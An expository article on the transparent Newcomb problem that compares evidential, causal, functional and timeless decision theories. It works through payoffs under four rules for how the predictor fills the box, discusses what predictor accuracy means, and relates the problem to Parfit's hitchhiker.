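# Transparent Newcomb problems: choosing after seeing what a predictor did

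## Newcomb's problem, the rival decision theories, and what transparent boxes change

A transparent Newcomb problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. A predictor has already acted on its prediction of the agent's choice, and the agent sees the result before choosing. In the standard version, the agent sees a million dollars in a glass box. The predictor put the money there because it expected the agent, on seeing it, to leave an additional thousand dollars behind. The agent must now decide whether to leave the thousand. Philosophers disagree about whether doing so is rational, and those who think it is disagree about why.

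The transparent Newcomb problem is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. In Nozick's version, the agent cannot see what the predictor did.

### The ordinary problem

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and always holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only B ("one-box") or take both boxes ("two-box"). Earlier, a predictor predicted the choice and put the million in B if and only if it expected the agent to one-box. The predictor has since left, and the contents of B will not change. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this. Dollars stand for how much the agent values each outcome.

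| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. But with a predictor this good, nearly everyone ends up in the top left cell or the bottom right one, and the top left pays far more. Nozick framed the problem as a clash between these two observations.

Newcomb's problem can be stated without boxes. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a retelling by the philosopher James Joyce in which a psychologist stops you on Monday on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, the psychologist deposited a million dollars in your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept. This version makes it easy to see that refusing the bill on Monday does not affect Friday's deposit.

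### Three ways to suppose an act

The main rival theories agree that an agent should maximise expected utility. To do this, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. The theories disagree about which probabilities to use, because evaluating an act requires the agent to suppose that it performs the act, and there is more than one way to suppose this.

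Evidential decision theory (EDT) supposes an act by *conditioning* on it. The agent treats the act as a piece of news and revises every belief on which the news bears. Writing V for the value of the outcome and x for whatever the agent has observed so far, an EDT agent picks the act a that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{ACT}=a,\ \mathrm{OBS}=x)$$

In the ordinary problem the agent has observed nothing that bears on B, so x drops out. The news "I one-box" makes it 99% likely that B is full, and the news "I two-box" makes it 99% likely that B is empty:

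- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT one-boxes, and it would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) notes that one-boxing wins on this measure whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. With a predictor that is right 51% of the time, whichever way people choose, the difference is 0.02.

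Causal decision theory (CDT), which Lewis favoured, supposes an act by *intervening*. Picture the agent's beliefs as a list of equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of its causes. To intervene on the act, as Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the operation, one deletes the equation for the act, sets the act to a constant by hand, and recomputes whatever lies causally downstream. Everything else stays as it was. With the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" as the symbol for this surgery, a CDT agent maximises

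$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x)$$

The prediction came before the act, so it isn't downstream, and the probability that B is full is the same number p under both suppositions:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever probability p the agent assigns to B being full. Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* gives the example of p = 1%, where one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. This means a CDT agent can know that it is about to two-box, and so that B is probably empty, and still have no reason to change its mind.

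*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, illustrates the two kinds of supposing with a standard pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, because we know that Kennedy was shot and we treat the supposition as evidence about who did it. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is doubtful, because now we hold the rest of the past fixed, remove Oswald's shot, and ask what would have happened next. EDT bases choices on the first kind of conditional, and CDT bases them on the second.

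Many philosophers reject EDT, even though it does well in Newcomb's problem, because conditioning on one's own action has an awkward consequence. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would then be bad news about the lesion, so an EDT agent refrains, although refraining does nothing to prevent the cancer. A CDT agent smokes. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who feels the urge to smoke already has the bad news, and smoking adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the example badly confused and use it mainly because of its place in the literature. The example still shows what people mean when they accuse EDT of managing the news.

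### Intervening on a decision function

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, supposes something else again. An agent carries out some decision function, a mapping from beliefs, goals and observations to acts. A good predictor has a model of that function. FDT tells the agent to suppose that the *function* has a certain output, and to let everything that follows the function's output change along with it. The agent's body follows it, and so does the predictor's model. An FDT agent maximises

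$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a))$$

Here P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for a graph of what depends on what. The observation x now specifies which output of the function the agent is supposing, instead of appearing after the bar as something the agent conditions on.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the dependence with two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and neither causes the other to do so. If we imagine that the sum came to something else, we have to imagine both displays changing. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and a plainer name is logical dependence. Two things depend logically on a function when both follow its output. The calculators' colours are not related in this way, even if both happen to be pink, because supposing that the first is green gives no reason to suppose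 that the second is.

In the ordinary problem, the FDT agent supposes that its function outputs "one-box", which makes B 99% likely to be full, and then that it outputs "two-box", which makes B 99% likely to be empty. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as EDT's. FDT and EDT disagree in the lesion case because a lesion contains no model of anyone's decision function. The FDT agent supposes that its function outputs "smoke", finds that its chance of cancer is unchanged, and smokes.

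Timeless decision theory (TDT) is an older relative of FDT. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* presents it as an extension of causal decision networks. A TDT agent draws a causal graph, adds nodes for the results of computations, including its own, and intervenes on the node for its own computation. Otherwise it reasons much like a CDT agent, including by updating on what it sees. FDT drops this updating. In the formulation its inventors prefer, an FDT agent chooses a policy, a plan that assigns an act to each possible observation.

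Both theories need an account of how to work out logical dependence. Logic fixes what a function outputs on a given input, so all but one of the suppositions that an FDT agent considers are logically impossible, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. CDT largely has the account it needs for causal dependence, because Pearl explained how to work out causal structure from data. Nobody has done the same for logical dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Newcomb's problem hides the difficulty because it stipulates that the predictor has modelled the agent, so the dependence graph is already given.

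Sjölander draws a causal arrow from an agent's decision theory to the prediction and asks which theory a policy-maker should want a population to adopt. For the boxes above, EDT beats CDT by this measure if switching everyone from CDT to EDT lowers the probability of a two-boxing prediction by more than 0.001. This result ranks theories by the benefit of having adopted them, so a causal decision theorist can accept it and still say that taking both boxes is the better act once the predictor has gone.

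### Making box B transparent

In the transparent version, the agent sees into B before it chooses. Its choice may depend on what it sees, so the predictor can no longer simply predict what the agent will do. Under the standard rule, the predictor fills B if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing B full. The question is whether an agent that sees the million in B should leave the $1,000 in A.

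Discussions of such a case go back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 paper on causal decision theory, although nothing in their variant is made of glass. In the sentence that Greene quotes from the 1981 reprint, the subject takes the contents of the opaque box first, learns what they are, and only then chooses whether to take the thousand dollars as well. What changes is the order of events. The effect on the agent's information is the same as that of a glass box, and Greene gets it again in Joyce's version by having the psychologist announce whether he made the deposit. (Older texts can mislead here. Greene points out that David Gauthier, Derek Parfit and John Broome use "transparency" for the fact that others can predict the agent, which is already a feature of the ordinary problem.)

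Yudkowsky and Soares credit the version with two see-through boxes to Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. Drescher described the case again in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. The predictor runs a simulation that tentatively presumes that the agent sees a million dollars in the larger box, and it puts the money in the real box if and only if the simulated agent then takes that box alone. In the ordinary problem, Drescher observes, the agent can't see into the larger box to learn how the simulation came out, so the simulation never has to predict its own result. When the box is clear, the agent can see that result, so the predictor has to give the simulated agent some assumed contents instead.

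The problem's originators also reached opposite conclusions. Gibbard and Harper defended two-boxing, while Drescher argued for taking only the million, though he granted that this advice was too counterintuitive to make convincing in a short talk.

EDT recommends one-boxing when B is opaque because doing so would be good news about B's contents. An agent who sees that a transparent B is full already has that news. Conditional on what it sees, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000, so an EDT agent takes both boxes. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* adds that when such an agent imagines two-boxing, it concludes that the predictor has just made a mistake, not that its eyes deceive it and B is really empty. This requires a fallible predictor, since otherwise the agent would be conditioning on something impossible. CDT's argument carries over with p set to 1,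 and it also recommends taking both boxes. The two theories therefore agree when B is transparent, even though they disagree when it is opaque. Since a competent predictor can foresee this, agents of both kinds will nearly always find B empty.

But some people one-box for reasons other than EDT's. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports teaching the ordinary problem to undergraduates and finding that few of the one-boxers were following EDT. They reasoned that committing to one-boxing makes the predictor likely to put the million in, and many agreed after some discussion that this reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. It is a good reason to commit before the prediction, but an agent who already sees the money needs a further explanation of why it still applies. That explanation involves two separate questions.

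If only the effects of an act depend on the agent's choice, the contents of box B don't, and seeing them doesn't change the argument. If the prediction depends logically on the agent's decision function, then so do B's contents, even after the agent has looked. Drescher, who takes this second view, accepts that the million is there, that the agent sees it and that it cannot vanish, but still holds that if the agent were to take both boxes, the box would not have contained a million.

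Decision theories differ on which beliefs the agent should use to evaluate the choice. An updateful agent uses the beliefs it has after looking, when it is certain or nearly certain that B is full. An updateless agent uses the beliefs it had before looking, when B could have been full or empty, and asks which response to a full box scores best by those beliefs.

A theory can give an unusual answer to one question and the usual answer to the other. An agent that sets aside what it has seen but counts only causal consequences still treats the prediction as fixed, with some prior probability p that the box is full. It therefore values a policy of two-boxing on a full box at p × $1,000 more than a policy of one-boxing there, so setting aside the observation isn't enough to make an agent leave the $1,000. TDT does the reverse, updating on the full box but counting logical dependence. According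 to Arbital, it one-boxes, because in its causal model B would have been empty if its algorithm had output "take both".

Yudkowsky and Soares list only two differences between FDT's formula and CDT's: what the agent intervenes on and how it handles observations. FDT one-boxes in front of the full box, but we can't tell from this which difference is responsible. TDT looks like evidence that the first is enough, provided that an agent can coherently be certain that B is full while holding that B would be empty if it chose differently. The answer may also depend on the predictor's rule, because an agent can have one response ready for a full box and another for an empty one, and the rule determines which response the predictor consults.

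## What the predictor predicts: four rules for filling the box

An agent that can see into box B can either one-box or two-box when B is full, and likewise when B is empty, so it could have any of four policies. Always one-boxing and always two-boxing ignore the contents of B. The other two policies depend on what the agent sees. An agent with the *conforming* policy one-boxes if B is full and two-boxes if B is empty, so it does what the contents suggest the predictor expected. An agent with the *contrarian* policy two-boxes if B is full and one-boxes if B is empty. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls these agents conformists and rebels.

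Whoever states the problem therefore has to say which act or acts the predictor is predicting. There are four main options:

- **Full-box rule:** the predictor fills B if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing B full.
- **Empty-box rule:** the predictor fills B if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing B empty.
- **Both-contents rule:** the predictor fills B if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box whatever B turned out to hold.
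- **Actual-choice rule:** the predictor fills B if and only if it predicts that the agent will in fact one-box.

The full-box rule is the most common in recent work. Arbital uses it, and so does *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which compares how well agents with different decision theories do against such a predictor. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the both-contents rule in an argument about agents that may be inside a simulation.

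Under all four rules, a predictor that makes no mistakes fills B for agents that always one-box and leaves it empty for agents that always two-box. The rules give different results only for conforming and contrarian agents.

### What each policy earns

Under each of the first three rules, the predictor answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's policy and fills B if its answer is yes. Suppose it answers correctly with probability 0.99 whatever the true answer is, so B is full with probability 0.99 if the true answer is yes and 0.01 if it is no. The table shows each policy's payoff from a full box and from an empty one, then its expected payoff under each rule, with the best in bold.

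| Policy | B is full | B is empty | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Both-contents rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 | $990,000 | **$990,000** |
| Conforming (one-box on full, two-box on empty) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | **$990,010** | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Contrarian (two-box on full, one-box on empty) | $1,001,000 | $0 | $10,010 | **$990,990** | $10,010 |
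| Always two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Six calculations give all twelve expected payoffs:

- Always one-box. The true answer is yes under all three rules: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Conforming, under the full-box rule. The true answer is yes: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- Conforming, under the other two rules. The true answer is no: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990.
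- Contrarian, under the empty-box rule. The true answer is yes: 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,990.
- Contrarian, under the other two rules. The true answer is no: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010.
- Always two-box. The true answer is no under all three rules: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give the same two figures for the full-box rule, $990,010 for the conforming policy and $11,000 for always two-boxing. Their printed working for the second figure omits the $1,000 in A that the agent also takes when the predictor wrongly fills B. It counts only $1,000,000 for that case, which would make the total $10,990. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* includes the extra amount in its formula for taking both boxes, (1 − p)(High + Low)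 + p × Low, where p is the predictor's accuracy and High and Low are the two prizes.

Each rule makes a different policy best because the predictor ignores different acts under each. Under the full-box rule, the predictor ignores what the agent would do with an empty box, so the agent loses nothing by planning to take the $1,000 there. An agent that one-boxes on a full box sees an empty box in only 1% of games, so the conforming policy beats always one-boxing by only $10. Under the empty-box rule, the predictor ignores what the agent would do with a full box. An agent that one-boxes on an empty box finds B full in 99% of games, so taking the extra $1,000 then is worth $990 on average. Under the both-contents rule, the predictor considers both acts, and two-boxing in either case lowers the agent's chance of the million by 98 percentage points.

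There is therefore no general argument for leaving $1,000 beside a visible million. Under the full-box and both-contents rules, the best policy includes leaving it. Under the empty-box rule, the best policy is to take both boxes whenever B is full, because the agent gains nothing by leaving the $1,000. The expected payoffs in the table are for plans an agent might make before looking. Whether it should still follow the best plan after looking is a further question, and a harder one if the box is empty.

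None of this needs a predictor as good as 99%. Under the full-box rule, the conforming policy beats always two-boxing whenever

$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000 + (1-p) \times 1{,}000 \;>\; (1-p) \times 1{,}001{,}000 + p \times 1{,}000$$

which holds for any accuracy p above about 50.03%. The corresponding threshold is also about 50.03% for the contrarian policy under the empty-box rule, and 50.05% for always one-boxing under the both-contents rule. So a predictor only slightly better than a coin flip is enough to make the same policies best.

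### Why the actual-choice rule breaks down

The actual-choice rule has no column in the table because it doesn't settle what conforming and contrarian agents would find in B. In the transparent problem, the predictor's own action affects what the agent does. The rule still sounds like the most natural way to carry over the ordinary problem, and MacDermott and colleagues point to papers by David Gauthier and Frank Arntzenius that state the transparent problem this way.

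A predictor following this rule can't correctly predict what a contrarian agent will do. If it predicts that the agent will one-box, it fills B, and the agent sees the full box and two-boxes. If it predicts that the agent will two-box, it leaves B empty, and the agent sees the empty box and one-boxes. More skill or computing power wouldn't help, because either prediction would be false. Arbital concludes that no predictor can follow this rule for every possible agent.

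Conforming agents cause the opposite problem. A conforming agent one-boxes if the predictor predicts one-boxing and fills B, and two-boxes if the predictor predicts two-boxing and leaves B empty. Either prediction would be correct, so requiring the predictor to be right doesn't determine whether the agent gets $1,000,000 or $1,000. If B is full with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, but the problem as stated doesn't specify q.

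Allowing the predictor some mistakes doesn't fix this. However often it fills B, it is always wrong about contrarian agents and always right about conforming ones, so its accuracy can't be 99% for either type.

A commenter on *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a perfect predictor is possible. But the commenter adds that a perfect predictor that also reveals something about its prediction is often impossible, because the agent can then do the opposite.

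### Banning policies, or predicting something else

One remedy is to keep the rule but restrict which agents may face the problem, as Meacham (2010) does for the Gibbard and Harper variant in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He excludes any agent whose disposition would make correct prediction impossible, such as the contrarian. For the conforming agent, whose choice the predictor can effectively decide, Meacham assumes that the predictor is "stingy" and leaves B empty.

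The ban doesn't harm Meacham's argument. He is discussing whether making its followers richer counts in favour of a decision theory, and he needs a case in which evidential and causal agents both do badly. Both kinds of agent always two-box here, so the ban excludes neither. He adds a similar restriction to a betting problem by Arntzenius, in which a predictor announces before each baseball game between the Yankees and the Red Sox whether the agent will win its bet. Meacham excludes an agent that bets on the Red Sox when told it will win and on the Yankees when told it will lose, because either announcement would turn out false whenever the Yankees won.

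The ban is awkward as a general solution if we want to know which of the four policies is best, because it excludes one of them. A contrarian policy doesn't take any unusual ability. An agent only has to look at the box and act on what it sees, which the problem already assumes it can do. The stingy predictor is also an extra stipulation, and it changes the results. With it, B is full only for agents that always one-box, exactly as it would be with a perfect predictor following the both-contents rule. A generous predictor would also fill B for conforming agents, and the results for every permitted agent would match those of the full-box rule.

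*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* shows how the same choice comes up when the predictor works by simulation. Suppose the predictor first simulates the agent in front of a full box. If the simulated agent one-boxes, its act matches the contents, so the predictor stops and fills the real box. Otherwise the predictor simulates the agent in front of an empty box. This predictor gives the million to a conforming agent. A predictor that begins with the empty box gives the same agent $1,000, because the first simulation produces a match. For a contrarian agent, neither simulation produces a match, so the predictor needs a default. The essay discusses leaving both A and B empty to discourage agents from being contrarian.

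Gary Drescher's remedy is to change what the predictor predicts. His predictor follows the full-box rule, which gives a definite result for all four policies. If the agent is a contrarian, the predictor correctly predicts that the agent would two-box on a full box, and it leaves B empty. The agent then sees an empty box and one-boxes. This doesn't refute the prediction, which was about a full box.

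A predictor that simulates the agent only in front of a full box follows the full-box rule, and one that simulates the agent only in front of an empty box follows the empty-box rule. A predictor that simulates both cases and fills B only if the agent one-boxes in both follows the both-contents rule.

MacDermott and colleagues propose a principle that explains why Drescher's remedy works. They say an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's *decision rule*, not on its decision. This dependence may be causal, logical or merely evidential. In a problem with a single choice, a decision rule is the same as a policy. A prediction about how the agent would respond to one particular observation is a special case, since the policy determines that response.

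Their argument uses the same kind of graph as their comparison of six decision theories. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the probabilities of the second depend on the first. The probability of a complete outcome is the product of the probabilities of each variable given those with arrows into it. This works only if the graph has no cycles. In the transparent problem the agent sees the result of the prediction, so an arrow runs from the prediction to the act. Under the actual-choice rule the prediction also depends on the act, so another arrow runs from the act to the prediction, which creates a cycle.

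The cycle matters because the problem independently specifies how the act depends on the contents, which is the agent's policy, and how the contents depend on the act, which is the predictor's accuracy. There may be no set of probabilities that satisfies both. A contrarian agent one-boxes only when B is empty, so the probability that B is full given that it one-boxes is 0, while the problem requires it to be 0.99. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this conflict does not depend on causation. For a contrarian, it is false even as a statistical claim that B is full in 99% of the cases in which the agent one-boxes and empty in 99% of the cases in which it two-boxes.

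Making the prediction depend on the policy removes the cycle. Arrows then run from the policy to the contents, and from the policy and the contents to the act. Writing π for the policy, c for the contents of B and a for the act,

$$\Pr(\pi, c, a) = \Pr(\pi)\,\Pr(c \mid \pi)\,\Pr(a \mid \pi, c)$$

Any choice of probabilities for the three factors on the right gives a consistent joint distribution. Under the full-box rule, the second factor gives B a 0.99 probability of being full if π one-boxes on a full box, and 0.01 otherwise. Under the third factor, the agent does what π assigns to the contents it sees. A contrarian agent is consistent with this model and finds B full 1% of the time.

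The principle guarantees that a problem is consistent, but a problem can be consistent without it. For example, the actual-choice rule gives a consistent problem if every agent in the population ignores the contents of B. The principle also does not favour any of the first three rules, because all of them make the prediction depend on the policy. Anyone who says what an agent should do with transparent boxes still has to say which rule the predictor follows.

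### What "99% accurate" means

In the ordinary problem, anyone can check the predictor's record by comparing each prediction with what the agent then did. Under the full-box rule, only predictions of one-boxing can be checked this way. If the predictor expects an agent to one-box on seeing a full box, it fills B, and the agent's choice shows whether the prediction was right. If it expects the agent to two-box, it leaves B empty, so the agent never faces the situation the prediction was about.

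Arbital therefore applies the predictor's success rate only to the testable cases. Everyone who has seen a full box so far has one-boxed. Some people who saw an empty box were indignant, but given the predictor's record, they were probably wrong about what they would have done, according to Arbital.

This inference needs an extra assumption. The record shows how often the agent one-boxes when B is full, while the expected payoffs in the table depend on how often B is full for an agent that would one-box, and these two frequencies can be very different. A very cautious predictor might fill B for only one in ten of the agents that would one-box on a full box, and for nobody else. Its record in the testable cases would be flawless, but nine in ten of those agents would find B empty. A conforming agent could expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900 from this predictor, which is much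 more than the $1,000 an agent gets by always two-boxing but only about a tenth of the figure in the table.

A good predictor can also look unreliable when judged only by the agents that see a full box. Suppose the predictor from the table meets 10,000 agents, of whom only 100 would one-box on a full box. It fills B for 99 of these and, by mistake, for 1% of the other 9,900, which is another 99 agents. Half of the 198 agents that see a full box then two-box, so the predictor appears to be right about only 50% of them, even though it has a 99% chance of being right about any given agent.

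The 99% in the table is therefore the predictor's accuracy about what agents would do in the relevant situation, including agents that never face it. The accuracy has to be 99% both among agents that would one-box in that situation and among those that wouldn't. An experimenter could test this by writing down the predictions, filling the boxes at random without telling the agents that the filling is random, and watching what they do.

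Under the other two rules, different evidence about the predictor's accuracy is missing. With the empty-box rule, the predictor fills B when it expects the agent to one-box on an empty box. The agent then never faces an empty box, so only predictions of two-boxing are tested. With the both-contents rule, an agent that sees a full box proves the predictor wrong if it two-boxes, but one-boxing doesn't prove the predictor right, because the agent might have two-boxed on an empty box. An agent that sees an empty box proves the predictor right if it two-boxes. If it one-boxes, it may be a contrarian that would have two-boxed on a full box, as the predictor expected, or an agent that always one-boxes and was misjudged.

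The both-contents rule also doesn't specify what the 99% applies to. In the table, the predictor makes a single prediction about the whole policy, and that prediction is right 99% of the time. If the predictor instead makes two independent predictions, one for each possible content of B, and each is right 99% of the time, an agent that always one-boxes finds B full with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so its expected payoff falls to $980,100.

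Agents that choose at random raise a similar question. *How to formalize predictors*, a LessWrong essay, asks what a predictor learns about an agent that decides by flipping a coin, and gives three possible answers:

- It learns the odds. Some problems then have no best policy. If the predictor fills B unless the agent is certain to two-box, the agent does better the closer its probability of two-boxing comes to 1, but it loses the million if it reaches 1.
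- It learns how the coin will land. This requires it to predict coins as well as minds.
- It draws its own sample, with the same odds as the agent's choice but independently of it. The essay prefers this answer.

For the full-box rule, the third answer means that the predictor samples what the agent does on seeing both boxes full. Randomising then gains the agent nothing. Say that it one-boxes on a full box with probability r and always two-boxes on an empty one. B is full with probability r, and the agent's expected payoff is

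$$r \times 1{,}000{,}000 + (1 - r^2) \times 1{,}000$$

The expected payoff rises with r up to r = 1. An agent that flips a fair coin expects $500,750, compared with $1,000,000 for one that reliably one-boxes.

### Predictors that never err

Raising the accuracy to 100% changes the problem for an agent that has already looked. Under the full-box rule, a perfect predictor never shows a full box to an agent that would two-box on seeing one, so the combination "B is full and I two-box" has probability 0. Calculating a conditional probability requires dividing by the probability of the condition, so an agent that tries to work out what to expect given this combination has to divide by zero. Even a small chance of error avoids this. If the agent thinks it 50% likely that it would two-box on a full box, and the predictor errs 1% of the time, the combination has probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and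 the agent can condition on it as usual. This is why Arbital stipulates a predictor that might be wrong next time.

*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* keeps the perfect predictor. If that predictor follows the full-box rule, an agent that would two-box cannot see a million dollars in B. Read literally, a problem that begins with the agent looking at the million therefore has only one consistent answer, so the agent has nothing to decide. The essay restores a real choice by weakening the claim that the agent sees a full box to the claim that either the agent sees one or the predictor simulates the agent seeing one.

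A commenter objected that there was no difficulty, because the predictor can show a simulated two-boxer a simulated full box and watch what happens. The commenter also wrote a small program to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome. The essay's author agreed with this reading but thought it needed a defence, because people usually state the problem with the agent itself seeing a full box and don't mention a simulation. On the commenter's reading, the predictor needs only the output of the agent's decision function for the input "B is full". The function has a definite output for that input even if a perfect predictor ensures that the agent never sees a full box.

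## Parfit's hitchhiker at the moment of payment

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor has no obvious reason to fill boxes with money based on a prediction. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the predictor is a driver who wants to get paid. Many people who would take both boxes think that a rational agent pays the driver. If the two problems are the same, they must give up at least one of those judgements.

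### Parfit's own case

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver nearby and offers her a great reward for taking him home. He can't pay until they get there, so he has to promise. But he is a hopeless liar, and a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He knows that paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would break his promise. The driver can tell, and she leaves him there. In the book's first printing, Parfit misses only a night's sleep at home, but later writers put his life at stake.

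Deciding to keep the promise would get the hitchhiker home, but Parfit argues that he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. He could make the decision only if he believed he was sometimes self-denying.

Parfit's target is the self-interest theory, which holds that each person's one supremely rational aim is that their own life go as well as possible, and that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. The desert case makes this theory "indirectly self-defeating", because someone who never acts against their own interests does worse than someone trustworthy. Parfit does not think this refutes the theory, since it recommends becoming trustworthy, if one can, because trustworthy people get home. When the trustworthy traveller then pays up, the theory still counts the payment as irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", because it was rational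 to become someone who would later act irrationally. He allows that it may be rational to keep a costly promise, but denies that the self-interest theory can show this.

### The choice in town

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the agent agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent considers dying as bad as losing $1,000,000. In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studied facial expressions, and both parties are perfectly selfish.

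After the ride, the agent is alive in town and chooses whether to pay or walk away. If death in the desert is valued at $0 and survival at $1,000,000, paying the $1,000 leaves the agent with $999,000.

A CDT agent refuses to pay because nothing it does now can put it back in the desert, and paying would only cost it $1,000. An EDT agent can already see that it is in town, so paying would give it no further evidence that it was rescued. It compares $999,000 for paying with $1,000,000 for refusing, and also refuses.

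Both agents can work this out in advance, so when the driver asks whether they will pay, they know that they won't. They can say yes anyway, but she will recognise the lie 99 times in 100. An agent that would refuse in town therefore expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. If the driver is equally good at recognising the truth, an agent that would pay expects 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010.

### How the two problems line up

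Yudkowsky and Soares call paying the driver "precisely equivalent" to one-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem, by which they mean the version with the full-box rule. Arbital says only that the problems are structurally similar. The parts correspond as follows:

| Transparent boxes, full-box rule | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|
| The predictor asks whether the agent would one-box on seeing B full | The driver asks whether the agent would pay on reaching town |
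| If yes, she puts $1,000,000 in B | If yes, she gives a ride worth $1,000,000 |
| The agent sees that B is full | The agent sees that it is in town |
| One-boxing means leaving $1,000 in A | Paying means giving up $1,000 |
| If B is empty, the agent can still take the $1,000 in A | If the driver leaves, the agent dies without a further choice |

Adding $1,000 to every outcome of the hitchhiker problem doesn't change which act is better, and it makes the payoffs equal to those in the transparent Newcomb problem. Paying in town then yields $1,000,000, the same as one-boxing on a full box. Refusing in town yields $1,001,000, the same as two-boxing on a full box, and dying in the desert yields $1,000, the same as two-boxing on an empty one. The expected payoff becomes $990,010 for an agent that would pay, the same as for the conforming policy under the full-box rule, and $11,000 for one that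 would refuse, the same as for always two-boxing under that rule.

A stranded hitchhiker has nothing left to decide, so the other two policies, always one-boxing and the contrarian policy, have no counterpart in this problem. The hitchhiker chooses only in the case that corresponds to seeing a full box, and the choice at the empty box is fixed in advance.

This difference changes the formal problem but hardly affects what to do with a full box. Under the full-box rule, a plan to one-box on a full box gains $979,010 over a plan to two-box on it if the agent would two-box on an empty box, and $979,990 if the agent would one-box on an empty box. The difference matters more under the empty-box and both-contents rules, where the predictor has to consider what the agent would do with an empty box, so the hitchhiker case can't illustrate either rule.

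The hitchhiker seems less paradoxical because an agent left in the desert never gets to choose whether to pay. No agent can have the policy of paying only if it is left there, so no agent can falsify every prediction as a contrarian does under the actual-choice rule. But for an honest agent, either prediction can be correct. If the driver considers only whether the agent will in fact pay, she could predict that an honest agent won't, drive off, and be right, since an agent that never reaches the city never pays. To rescue honest agents reliably, she has to predict whether they would pay if she took them to the city.

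### Reading an intention or predicting an act

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the driver as a lie detector, but when they argue for the equivalence, they describe her as predicting whether the agent will pay. A lie detector reveals what someone thinks now, which may differ from what they do later. An agent might sincerely intend to pay, then change its mind after reaching town. Even a perfect lie detector would have passed it, because the agent told no lie.

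This gap can change the formal problem, because the agent may be able to affect its intentions while still in the desert. Suppose that the driver rescues 99% of the agents that sincerely intend to pay, whatever they go on to do. An agent that intends to pay and does so expects $989,010. An agent that intends to pay and then refuses expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A CDT agent therefore has a causal reason to form the intention in the desert and another to drop it in town. Forming an intention and later dropping it doesn't work against a predictor who follows the full-box rule, because she considers what the agent would do in front of the full box.

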